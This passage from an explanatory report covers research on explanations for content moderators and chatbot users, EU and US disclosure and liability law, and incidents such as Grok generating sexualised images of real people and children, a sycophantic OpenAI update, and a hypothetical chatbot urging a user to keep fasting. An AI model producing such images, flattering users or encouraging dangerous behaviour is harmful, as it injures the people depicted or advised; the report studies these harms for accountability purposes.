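Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets, meaning that the majority verdict differed from the one people gave without an explanation. This figure probably overstates the effect, so the average ratings are better evidence. Only three people rated each combination of tweet and explanation, and different people rated the tweets without explanations, so some verdicts would have differed even if the explanations had no effect.

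Showing both sides takes more of the reader's time. Longer, step-by-step arguments for both verdicts led to fewer misclassifications than the short ones. But the longer arguments averaged 173 words per tweet, and 69 of 300 people did not scroll far enough to read them in full.

A newer experiment also favours showing both sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied how users who report an illegal post, such as hate speech, choose which German law it breaks. They divided 450 participants into three groups. One group had no help, one saw a language-model assistant suggest a single law with a short reason, and one saw arguments for and against several laws. Participants with an assistant each reported two illegal posts, and the assistant was wrong about one of them.

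When the assistant was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the right law more often than those who saw a single suggestion. Their mistakes were also legally closer to the right answer, particularly when the assistant had suggested a similar law or one that was too broad. A correct single suggestion led to faster decisions. But the reasons people wrote in their reports were no better with a single suggestion than without help, and were sometimes worse.

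An explanation can also point out what a reviewer may have missed, without arguing for a verdict. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to do this. It reads a text along with an earlier recommendation and lists "signals", short findings about the text that the recommendation does not already reflect. Its reward depends on

value of the signals = best result with the recommendation and the signals − best result with the recommendation alone

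Suppose that 60% of the chatbot replies flagged by an earlier reviewer are toxic. Someone who knows only that the replies were flagged does best by calling all of them toxic, and is right 60% of the time. Now suppose that half of the flagged replies quote the user's own insult, and that only 20% of these are toxic, while all the others are. Someone who knows which replies are quotations can call those non-toxic and the rest toxic. They will be right about 80% of the quotations and all of the rest, or 90% overall. The signal "quotes the user" therefore raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. The signal "contains an insult" would not raise it at all if every flagged reply contained one.

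In a preregistered experiment, participants judged whether a chatbot's last reply was toxic. Guo and colleagues report that the signals improved participants' decisions. Unlike the studies of tweets, this one tested how well people judge an AI system's own output.

Explanations can also affect how distressing the work is. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 lay participants, about half of them Asian, to judge 12 tweets that a filter had flagged as hateful, six of them wrongly. The tweets came from a collection about anti-Asian hate during the Covid pandemic. One group saw only the tweets, another saw them with highlighted words, and a third saw each tweet with a counterfactual, a slightly edited version that the filter would have passed.

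Participants rated six negative feelings before and after the task. The total rose by 3.4 points in the group without explanations and by 1.7 in the group with highlights, perhaps because people could look at the marked words without taking in the whole sentence. With counterfactuals, it rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants and 1.7 among the others. Asian participants in that group also finished about a quarter faster. The researchers warn that a platform could save money by giving this work to the people it distresses most. Several of these differences were only just statistically significant, and the study compared many outcomes, so the findings would need to be replicated.

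Neither kind of explanation made people good at spotting the filter's mistakes. They were right about 48% of the tweets with highlights and 47% with counterfactuals, no better than guessing. The paper reports the difference between the two as significant, but its printed averages are too close to support that. The tweets were difficult because Nguyen and colleagues chose the ones the filter classified with the least confidence. The counterfactuals could also mislead people. One removed only the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from a tweet that called Chinese people losers, and the filter passed the edited tweet although it still contained the insult.

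### Writers whose text a filter flags

A counterfactual explanation shows how to change a text so that it passes a filter, which is more useful to the writer than to a moderator. Writers often get no explanation. In a survey of 100 social media users reported in *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021), 52% of those who had a post removed by a person said they often or always received feedback, compared with 36% for automatic removals.

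Recast, a research tool, shows a comment's toxicity score as the writer types. It underlines the words that the toxicity filter gives most weight to and suggests replacements that lower the score. Fifty people each edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor and then four others with Recast. Another 1,458 people rated the edits without knowing which were made with Recast.

The filter still flagged 9.9% of the edits made with an ordinary editor but only 2.4% of those made with Recast. Human raters, however, found the Recast edits more toxic on average. Both kinds of edit preserved the original meaning about 60% of the time, so staying closer to the original does not by itself explain the difference. A more likely reason is that people with an ordinary editor had to judge for themselves whether a comment would still hurt someone, while people with Recast could replace words until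 the score fell.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Everyone used the ordinary editor first, so practice or boredom may have affected the comparison. Participants also edited strangers' comments instead of their own.

Recast was more successful at helping people understand the filter, and 80% of the editors said it did. One editor tested sentences and found that an affectionate one containing a swear word scored 100% for toxicity, while a wish that someone would not wake up tomorrow scored 2%. A writer could use results like these to appeal a removal or show a platform that its filter is faulty.

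A platform could tell writers which rule and which words caused a removal without showing them a live score. This would make it harder for writers to tailor their text to the filter, but it would prevent them from running tests like that one. Wright and colleagues point out that people trying to evade filters already do so by trial and error, so hiding the score mainly disadvantages writers who act in good faith.

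### Chatbot users

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how these reasons affect people who do not know the answer. They gave 308 participants eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

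| What the chatbot gave | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. The scores in the last column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

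Whether a company should show an explanation alongside the sources depends on how often its chatbot is right. If that share is p, the percentage of correct final answers is

- sources only: 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)
- sources and explanation: 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p)

People give the same number of correct answers with and without the explanation when the chatbot's accuracy, p, is about 0.57. If the chatbot is more accurate than that, adding the explanation gives more correct answers overall. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a wrong answer could lead someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, it may be better to leave out the explanation so that people catch more errors.

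Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open any. Some of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

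Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. With only three contradictory explanations, the difference may be partly due to the particular questions. Still, software that highlights contradictions in a chatbot's answer seems worth testing.

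People check evidence much more often when they do not have to follow a link. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

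Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. These rates did not differ significantly by whether people saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the system's uncertainty, or no explanation. People said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. Seeing an explanation reduced the share of people who opened all the documents from 83% to between 55% and 57%.

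Evidence can also persuade people for bad reasons. In a study by Warren and colleagues that removed the names of sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar pattern among people who rated whether sentences were factually correct. They relied too much on a model's verdict when they also saw its reasoning or its confidence. Neither evidence without a verdict nor a debate showing both sides made them less accurate on sentences that the model got wrong. However, the debate also did not help them when the model was right, and they may have ignored it.

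### Why the results differ

The Snapchat moderators could reach a verdict without help, so a wrong explanation gave them little reason to change it. Many of the lay reviewers were probably unsure, since without an explanation they rated the tweets labelled normal close to the middle of the scale. An argument for either side could therefore easily sway them. A platform that relies on untrained reviewers should probably ask for their own verdict before showing them the model's, or give them arguments on both sides.

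An explanation that refers to the particular text is more useful than a general rule, as the Snapchat experiment shows, but it can also be more persuasive when it is wrong. GPT-3's arguments, for example, were also specific. The value of an explanation therefore depends largely on whether the reader can check it. A moderator can see at once whether a tagged word really names a target, and a chatbot user can compare an answer with a source. But readers can't check a claim that a tweet "downplays" something against a document, because it is a matter of interpretation.

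These studies involved different people, tasks and explanations, so the reasons for their different results are uncertain. A better test would give the same explanations, some of them wrong, to both professional moderators and untrained reviewers.

The fact-checking results probably apply better to some harmful outputs than to others. Users can recognise "Get lost" as an insult without an explanation, but they are more likely to need help with dangerous advice that sounds reasonable, such as advice about medicines, because they may not know enough to see what is wrong with it. The chatbot's own explanation is a poor safeguard, since it will usually support the advice. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people also took ChatGPT's reasons as an at least partly accurate account of how it had reached its answer. When a chatbot gives such advice, it should show the relevant passage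 from a reliable source alongside it, not just a link to the source.

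## What does the law require developers and platforms to disclose?

Tencent, xAI and OpenAI largely chose what to reveal about their incidents. Disclosure laws limit that choice. In the European Union, the main ones are the AI Act of 2024, amended in July 2026, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which covers online platforms and search engines. In the United States, the main rules come from states such as California. The laws differ in who gets the information, but hardly any of it goes to the person a chatbot has abused.

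| Who receives the information | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Users | AI Act notices and labels | August 2026 |
| Users | DSA statements of reasons | 2023–24 |
| People affected by a decision | AI Act right to an explanation | August 2026 on paper |
| Regulators | AI Act model documentation and incident reports | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
| Regulators, later the public | DSA risk assessments | 2023 for the first platforms |
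| Researchers | DSA access to platforms' non-public data | October 2025 |
| The public and state officials | California's SB 53 | January 2026 |

### Notices and reasons for users

Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and requires labels on deepfakes. These rules took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Material generated before August 2 needs no mark or label, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

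A notice like this might have countered the rumour that a human had typed Yuanbao's insults, but it would not have explained why the system produced them. A mark can show that a sexualised picture came from an AI system, which the person in the picture usually knows already. Article 50 doesn't require the mark to show who asked for the picture or why no filter stopped it.

When a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must explain which facts it relied on, which law or rule the post broke, whether software detected the post or made the decision, and how to appeal. All but the smallest platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database.

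A statement of reasons can be complete without revealing that a filter treats groups differently. A platform that removes "My gay neighbours are loud" could truthfully cite its rule against insults and say that software made the decision. It would not have to disclose that the filter allows the same comment about straight neighbours. *A multidisciplinary analysis of transparent AI-driven toxicity detection tools* (Zangl, Loi and colleagues, 2025) found that methods for explaining toxicity filters lack standard measures of quality, which makes it hard to judge whether a filter complies with European law. Someone insulted by a chatbot gets no statement of reasons, because the platform has not restricted anything they posted.

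### The right to an explanation

Stanciu (2025) notes in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* that Article 86 contains the only right the AI Act gives to affected people. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The organisation must then explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Here, high-risk systems are those with uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and checking credit.

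An abusive reply from a chatbot rarely meets these conditions, because it usually involves no decision about the user, and neither ordinary conversation nor content moderation is on the list. Article 86 could apply if an employer rejected an applicant because a recruitment tool had written a racist summary of their CV, but the employer would only have to explain how it used the summary, not why the model wrote it.

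Lawmakers have also delayed the high-risk rules, so people probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which now apply to systems listed in Annex III from December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But Article 6(2), which classifies the listed systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. An employer could therefore argue that no recruitment tool is legally high-risk yet.

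The amended Article 111 supports the employer, because it applies the Act to high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with exceptions for banned practices and for systems used by public authorities. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The employer's reading seems stronger, although a court might disagree. On that reading, an unchanged recruitment tool could fall outside Article 86 even after 2027. Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press's *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* worry about the same gap.

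Data protection law can also entitle people to an explanation. An Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of how her data had been used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. This right also applies only to automated decisions about a person, so it would not help Jianghan find out why Yuanbao was rude.

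### What regulators can demand

Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, must document how they trained and tested them and give this documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if it asks. They must also tell companies that build products on a model what it can and cannot do. This could help those companies work out whether an abusive reply came from the model or from their own instructions to it. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from both duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

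Under the EU's AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A suicide encouraged by a chatbot could qualify, but a rude reply such as "Get lost" would not. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, such as ten days after a death. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, notes that following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

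In the amendments, the European Parliament and Council also gave the AI Office the power to order companies to give it access to the AI systems it supervises and to explain them. It can also make companies keep relevant data, inspect their premises and fine them for misleading answers. It supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, and chatbots that run on a model from the same corporate group. The AI Office could ask for the kind of evidence that xAI did not publish in July 2025, such as the results of its ablations. The public would see only the AI Office's published decisions, which leave out confidential information.

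The DSA relies more on companies to examine themselves. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The company must then reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish its reports, usually many months later.

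In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as services of this size, bringing the total to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT should be due in about December 2026. It will be an early example of how a company describes the risk of toxic output to a regulator when the regulated service is itself a chatbot.

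A recent case against Meta shows how the Commission can use such assessments. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to properly assess the risk of scam advertisements. The risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission compared Meta's reports with what was happening on its platforms, and did not need to explain how any single advertisement got through. But it had opened the proceedings in April 2024, and its findings are still preliminary.

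### Researchers and the fine on X

Regulators can't examine everything, so the DSA also lets outside researchers who study risks to society request data from very large platforms. They can ask for publicly visible data, but for non-public data they must apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and data security plans. The law doesn't entitle them to a model's weights, but they could in principle request records showing how often a platform's chatbot produces a certain kind of abuse.

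In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, ordering X to pay €120 million. One reason was that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly by banning them from collecting it automatically. The others were that X's archive of advertisements lacked important information, and that its paid blue check marks misled users about whose identity X had verified. The fine did not concern anything Grok had written.

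Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case on his side, as Law360 reports in *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Meanwhile, the Commission has approved X's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). If X follows the plan, the decision will have changed its conduct even if the fine is overturned.

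### What the public can read

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

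SB 53 would hardly ever apply to toxic output. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sexualised images of one person and the insults from Yuanbao fall far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on severe harm. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and is due to apply from January 2027.

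Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to publish how they respond when users express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Those figures could show whether a safeguard is in use, but not why a chatbot encouraged a particular person to harm themselves. The future of such state laws is uncertain because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

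Much of what the public knows still depends on what companies volunteer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a ranking led by Stanford researchers, scored 13 developers from 0 to 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. The average fell to 40 from 58 a year earlier, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The lower scores may partly reflect harder questions, since this was the first edition to change the original criteria. xAI may also have scored low partly because it did not submit its own report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the researchers had to compile one, but they did the same for Anthropic and four other companies.

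The gaps in disclosure are largest in the information outsiders would need to trace a harmful output. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine on "upstream" questions, which cover what goes into a model, such as data and labour. Business customers can refuse to buy a model they know too little about, while someone using a free chatbot has much less influence.

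### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs, including photographs of children, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It had examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a total of about 4.6 million and found 101 that appeared to show children in a sexualised way:

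101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but this evidence doesn't support the words "at least". The sample contained only 101 examples, so chance alone could put the true number about 4,500 higher or lower. Also, not every sexualised image meets the legal definition of abuse material. Even the low end of that range would be almost 1,700 images a day.

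X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA by then. Vergnolle, summarising a forthcoming study, found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" and treated the controls as adequate. X's measures for protecting children were mostly age checks on users, which do not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

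Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. This is persuasive, because users could summon Grok by tagging it in a post, and its images appeared in the replies. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before launching Grok's image features in Europe. That investigation was still open when Vergnolle's article appeared on December 3, 2026. Ireland's data protection authority is also investigating whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data and carried out a required impact assessment, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

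The amended AI Act makes omissions like X's more serious. For AI built into a very large platform, regulators now start from the DSA risk assessment. If a company leaves its chatbot out, the assessment won't mention the system they need to examine. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but it may use the information it collects only to enforce the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council add that using it under the DSA requires the company's agreement. So even if xAI gave the AI Office a full explanation of the images, the officials investigating X might not be able to use it.

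Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as general systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

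The safeguards that lawmakers list include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, writing safe prompts and filtering the output. Engineers would look for the cause of a harmful reply in much the same layers, so a provider that wants to defend itself has a reason to explain how each one works. But a regulator can check whether the result is reproducible by testing the system, without knowing anything about its weights, so the ban depends less on the provider's own account than a risk assessment does.

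### The case for secrecy

Companies object that disclosure can give away their trade secrets. Choosing and cleaning training data is expensive, and a competitor that knew the sources and methods could copy the results without paying for that work. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets and force it to speak against its will.

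Their other main argument is security. A detailed description of a filter can help people write prompts that get past it, and a description of a model's weaknesses can help attackers exploit them. Disclosing chat logs could also expose other users' private conversations. These concerns are reasonable, particularly for prompts that reliably produce images of child abuse, which nobody should publish.

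The law allows companies to withhold some confidential information under certain conditions. Under SB 53, developers can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. Under the DSA, a platform can object to researchers' request for non-public data on similar grounds, but it must propose another way to provide what they need. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to an authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

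Companies therefore have a much stronger case for withholding information from the public than from a regulator that would keep it confidential. The need for secrecy also doesn't justify every omission. X could have stated in its reports that Grok was able to edit photographs of real people, and that this created a risk to children, without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

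### Does seeing inside a system give anyone power over it?

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question a common assumption behind many disclosure rules, that seeing inside a system leads to understanding it and that understanding it makes it possible to control it. They argue that someone can read a system's code and not understand how it behaves, or understand a harm and be unable to stop it. They list ten limits of transparency, the first being that it can be disconnected from power. They recommend examining the whole system, including the people and institutions that run it, and not only its software.

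Nobody needed to look inside Grok to know that it was undressing people in images, because the images were public. The women in them could see what was happening but could do little except report the posts. According to Privacy International, several governments opened investigations, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok. X then restricted the feature. Public outrage and the threat of losing access to whole countries seem to have achieved more in a few weeks than risk reports had in three years.

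The Transparency Index found that Meta disclosed much less than it had the year before, but it has no power to make Meta disclose more. A high score also wouldn't prove that a model is safe, since a company can describe a careless process in great detail.

The fine on X is a partial counterexample, because a regulator could punish X for breaching its disclosure duty. Disclosure also helped in the Grok case. Without the reports that the DSA forced X to publish, Vergnolle could not have shown that X had never assessed Grok. A published report can be useful evidence if someone has the authority to act on it. Ananny and Crawford would have little reason to dispute this, since they object to relying on transparency alone.

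Regulators also have to use their authority. A day after the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but some countries may not be ready to enforce it. In The Brussels Times's *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warn that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper enforcement framework.

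## Who answers for the harm, and what must be proved?

A regulator can fine a company or order it to change a chatbot, but the fine does not go to the people the chatbot has harmed. To get compensation, they usually have to sue, which means choosing a defendant and proving it is legally responsible.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Choosing a defendant is hard when several organisations contributed to a reply. Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, calls this the problem of many hands. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers had made errors, engineers had left out mechanical safeguards, and the manufacturer was slow to accept that its machine was injuring people, so it was hard to hold any one of them to account.

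Nissenbaum describes three other barriers to accountability. People treat software bugs as inevitable, so nobody has to answer for them. They blame the computer. And companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does.

Chatbots raise the same barriers. Tencent's Yuanbao offers DeepSeek's model as well as Tencent's own, and Tencent called the chatbot's insults an anomaly, much as a company might dismiss a bug. Air Canada blamed the computer when its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement discounts. The airline suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

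Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although they had little practice at this because of automation.

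With a chatbot, the person closest to the harm may be a moderator who had seconds to check a model's classification, an employee who edited the prompt, or the user. xAI blamed an employee for the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism, and Musk partly blamed users for Grok's antisemitic posts. The employee may have been careless, but investigators who stop there won't learn why one person could change the prompt without review.

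### Who has which duties?

In an invented example, Anna, who is recovering from an eating disorder, tells the chatbot in a fitness app that she fainted while fasting. The chatbot urges her to keep fasting, she follows its advice, and she ends up in hospital. The fitness company built the chatbot on another company's model and wrote a system prompt telling it to keep users motivated.

The model's provider is responsible for how it trained and tested the model, and for telling its customers what the model can't safely do. The fitness company chose the audience, the prompt and the filter, and is best placed to notice complaints. Anna has some responsibility for her own safety, but she can reasonably expect a fitness app not to encourage dangerous fasting. The two companies may agree by contract which of them pays for a harmful reply, but that agreement doesn't bind Anna.

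Many hands are also a problem inside a company. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this in Commitment 8, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses in detail. A provider that signs up must assign four responsibilities:

- Risk ownership means managing a risk, usually as part of running the activity that creates it.
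- Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking their work.
- Oversight means supervising the whole process, for example through a committee of the board.
- Assurance means giving the board an independent opinion on whether the process works.

The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. Dividing responsibility this way might have helped at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released a sycophantic update despite its testers' concerns. A named risk owner would have had to justify the release, and it would have been harder to blame a junior engineer.

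The commitment covers only systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most powerful models. It would not apply to the fitness company, and probably not to a single reply like the one Anna received.

### What Anna would have to prove

In an ordinary negligence claim, Anna would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law recognises. Under strict product liability, she would have to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The table shows how three kinds of evidence could help.

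| What is in dispute | Logs | Test results | Explanations of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Earlier complaints show that the company could foresee the danger | Failures before release show the same | Little help |
| Fault or defect | Filter scores and staff messages show what the company knew | Failure rates with and without a safeguard | May point to a safer design |
| Causation | The conversation, model version and system prompt | Replays with one thing changed | May suggest what to change in a replay |
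| Damage | Messages may show when she followed the advice | No help | No help |

Whether a company was careless depends largely on what it could have done and at what cost. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is careless if they fail to take a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter for conversations about eating disorders would cost the fitness company $200,000 a year. Its own tests suggest the filter would prevent five injuries like Anna's, each causing a loss of $100,000. The expected loss of $500,000 is more than the cost of the filter, so leaving it out was careless. Courts seldom do this calculation literally, but it shows why a company's test results can matter more than an account of the model's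 features.

In a product liability claim, the court looks at the product instead of the company's conduct. Under California law, for example, a claimant can show that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which makes its design defective. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

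To prove causation, Anna must connect something the company did with the reply, and the reply with her injury. Replays can help her connect the company's conduct with the reply. Suppose that an expert runs her conversation 200 times with the instruction to keep users motivated and 200 times without it. The chatbot encourages fasting in 60 runs with the instruction (30%) and 12 runs without it (6%). The chance that a harmful reply was due to the instruction is then about

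(0.30 − 0.06) ÷ 0.30 = 0.80

This assumes that the instruction never prevented a harmful reply. Civil courts generally ask whether something was more likely than not, so 80% would be strong evidence. If the instruction had raised the rate only from 20% to 30%, the result would be 33%, and Anna might do better to blame the model or the missing filter.

A replay is reliable only if the expert has the right model version, system prompt and settings, all of which the companies hold. The chatbot's own explanation for its reply would be much weaker evidence, because such explanations often leave out what influenced the reply.

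Proving that the reply caused Anna's injury requires evidence about her, such as whether she had already decided to continue fasting and what her doctor had told her. A study of the model cannot provide that evidence. In cases of suicide, causation is often the hardest part of the claim to prove, because the person may have been in distress for many reasons.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

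European law is about to make some of these steps easier. In 2024, the EU updated its 1985 rules on compensation for defective products, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive from December 9, 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the old rules still apply to earlier ones. However, substantially modifying an earlier product, including through a software update, can bring it under the new rules.

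The directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in a data centre, and treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers. Anna could sue the fitness company as the maker of the app and the model's provider as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either, which largely solves the problem of many hands for her. The companies still have to settle their shares between themselves.

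Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. But a company that builds an exempt model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects. Manufacturers can also be liable for faults that an update introduces, or for failing to provide a necessary safety update.

Anna would still have to prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but the directive helps her in two ways. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. Anna might start with screenshots and medical records, and the court could then order the company to release logs, prompts and test results. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.

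The directive also contains presumptions in the claimant's favour. A court must presume that a product is defective if

- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Another presumption, meant for technically complex cases, applies if the claimant shows that the product is likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage, but finds this excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

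A model that nobody can explain may therefore count against the company instead of the injured person. This gives the company a reason to keep good records and study its model, since it may need the records and findings to rebut a presumption. But Anna can't rely only on the model being hard to explain. She still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and replays could help her do that.

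The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. Jianghan would therefore receive no compensation under it for being told "Get lost". A woman whom Grok undressed in a picture would need evidence of medically recognised psychological harm, although she might have a claim for the breach of privacy under other laws.

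One important defence will let companies argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, unless the member state has ruled this defence out. The test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the company knew. Research on explanations may weaken this defence, because a company may struggle to argue that nobody could have found a harmful persona if a published method can detect it during fine-tuning.

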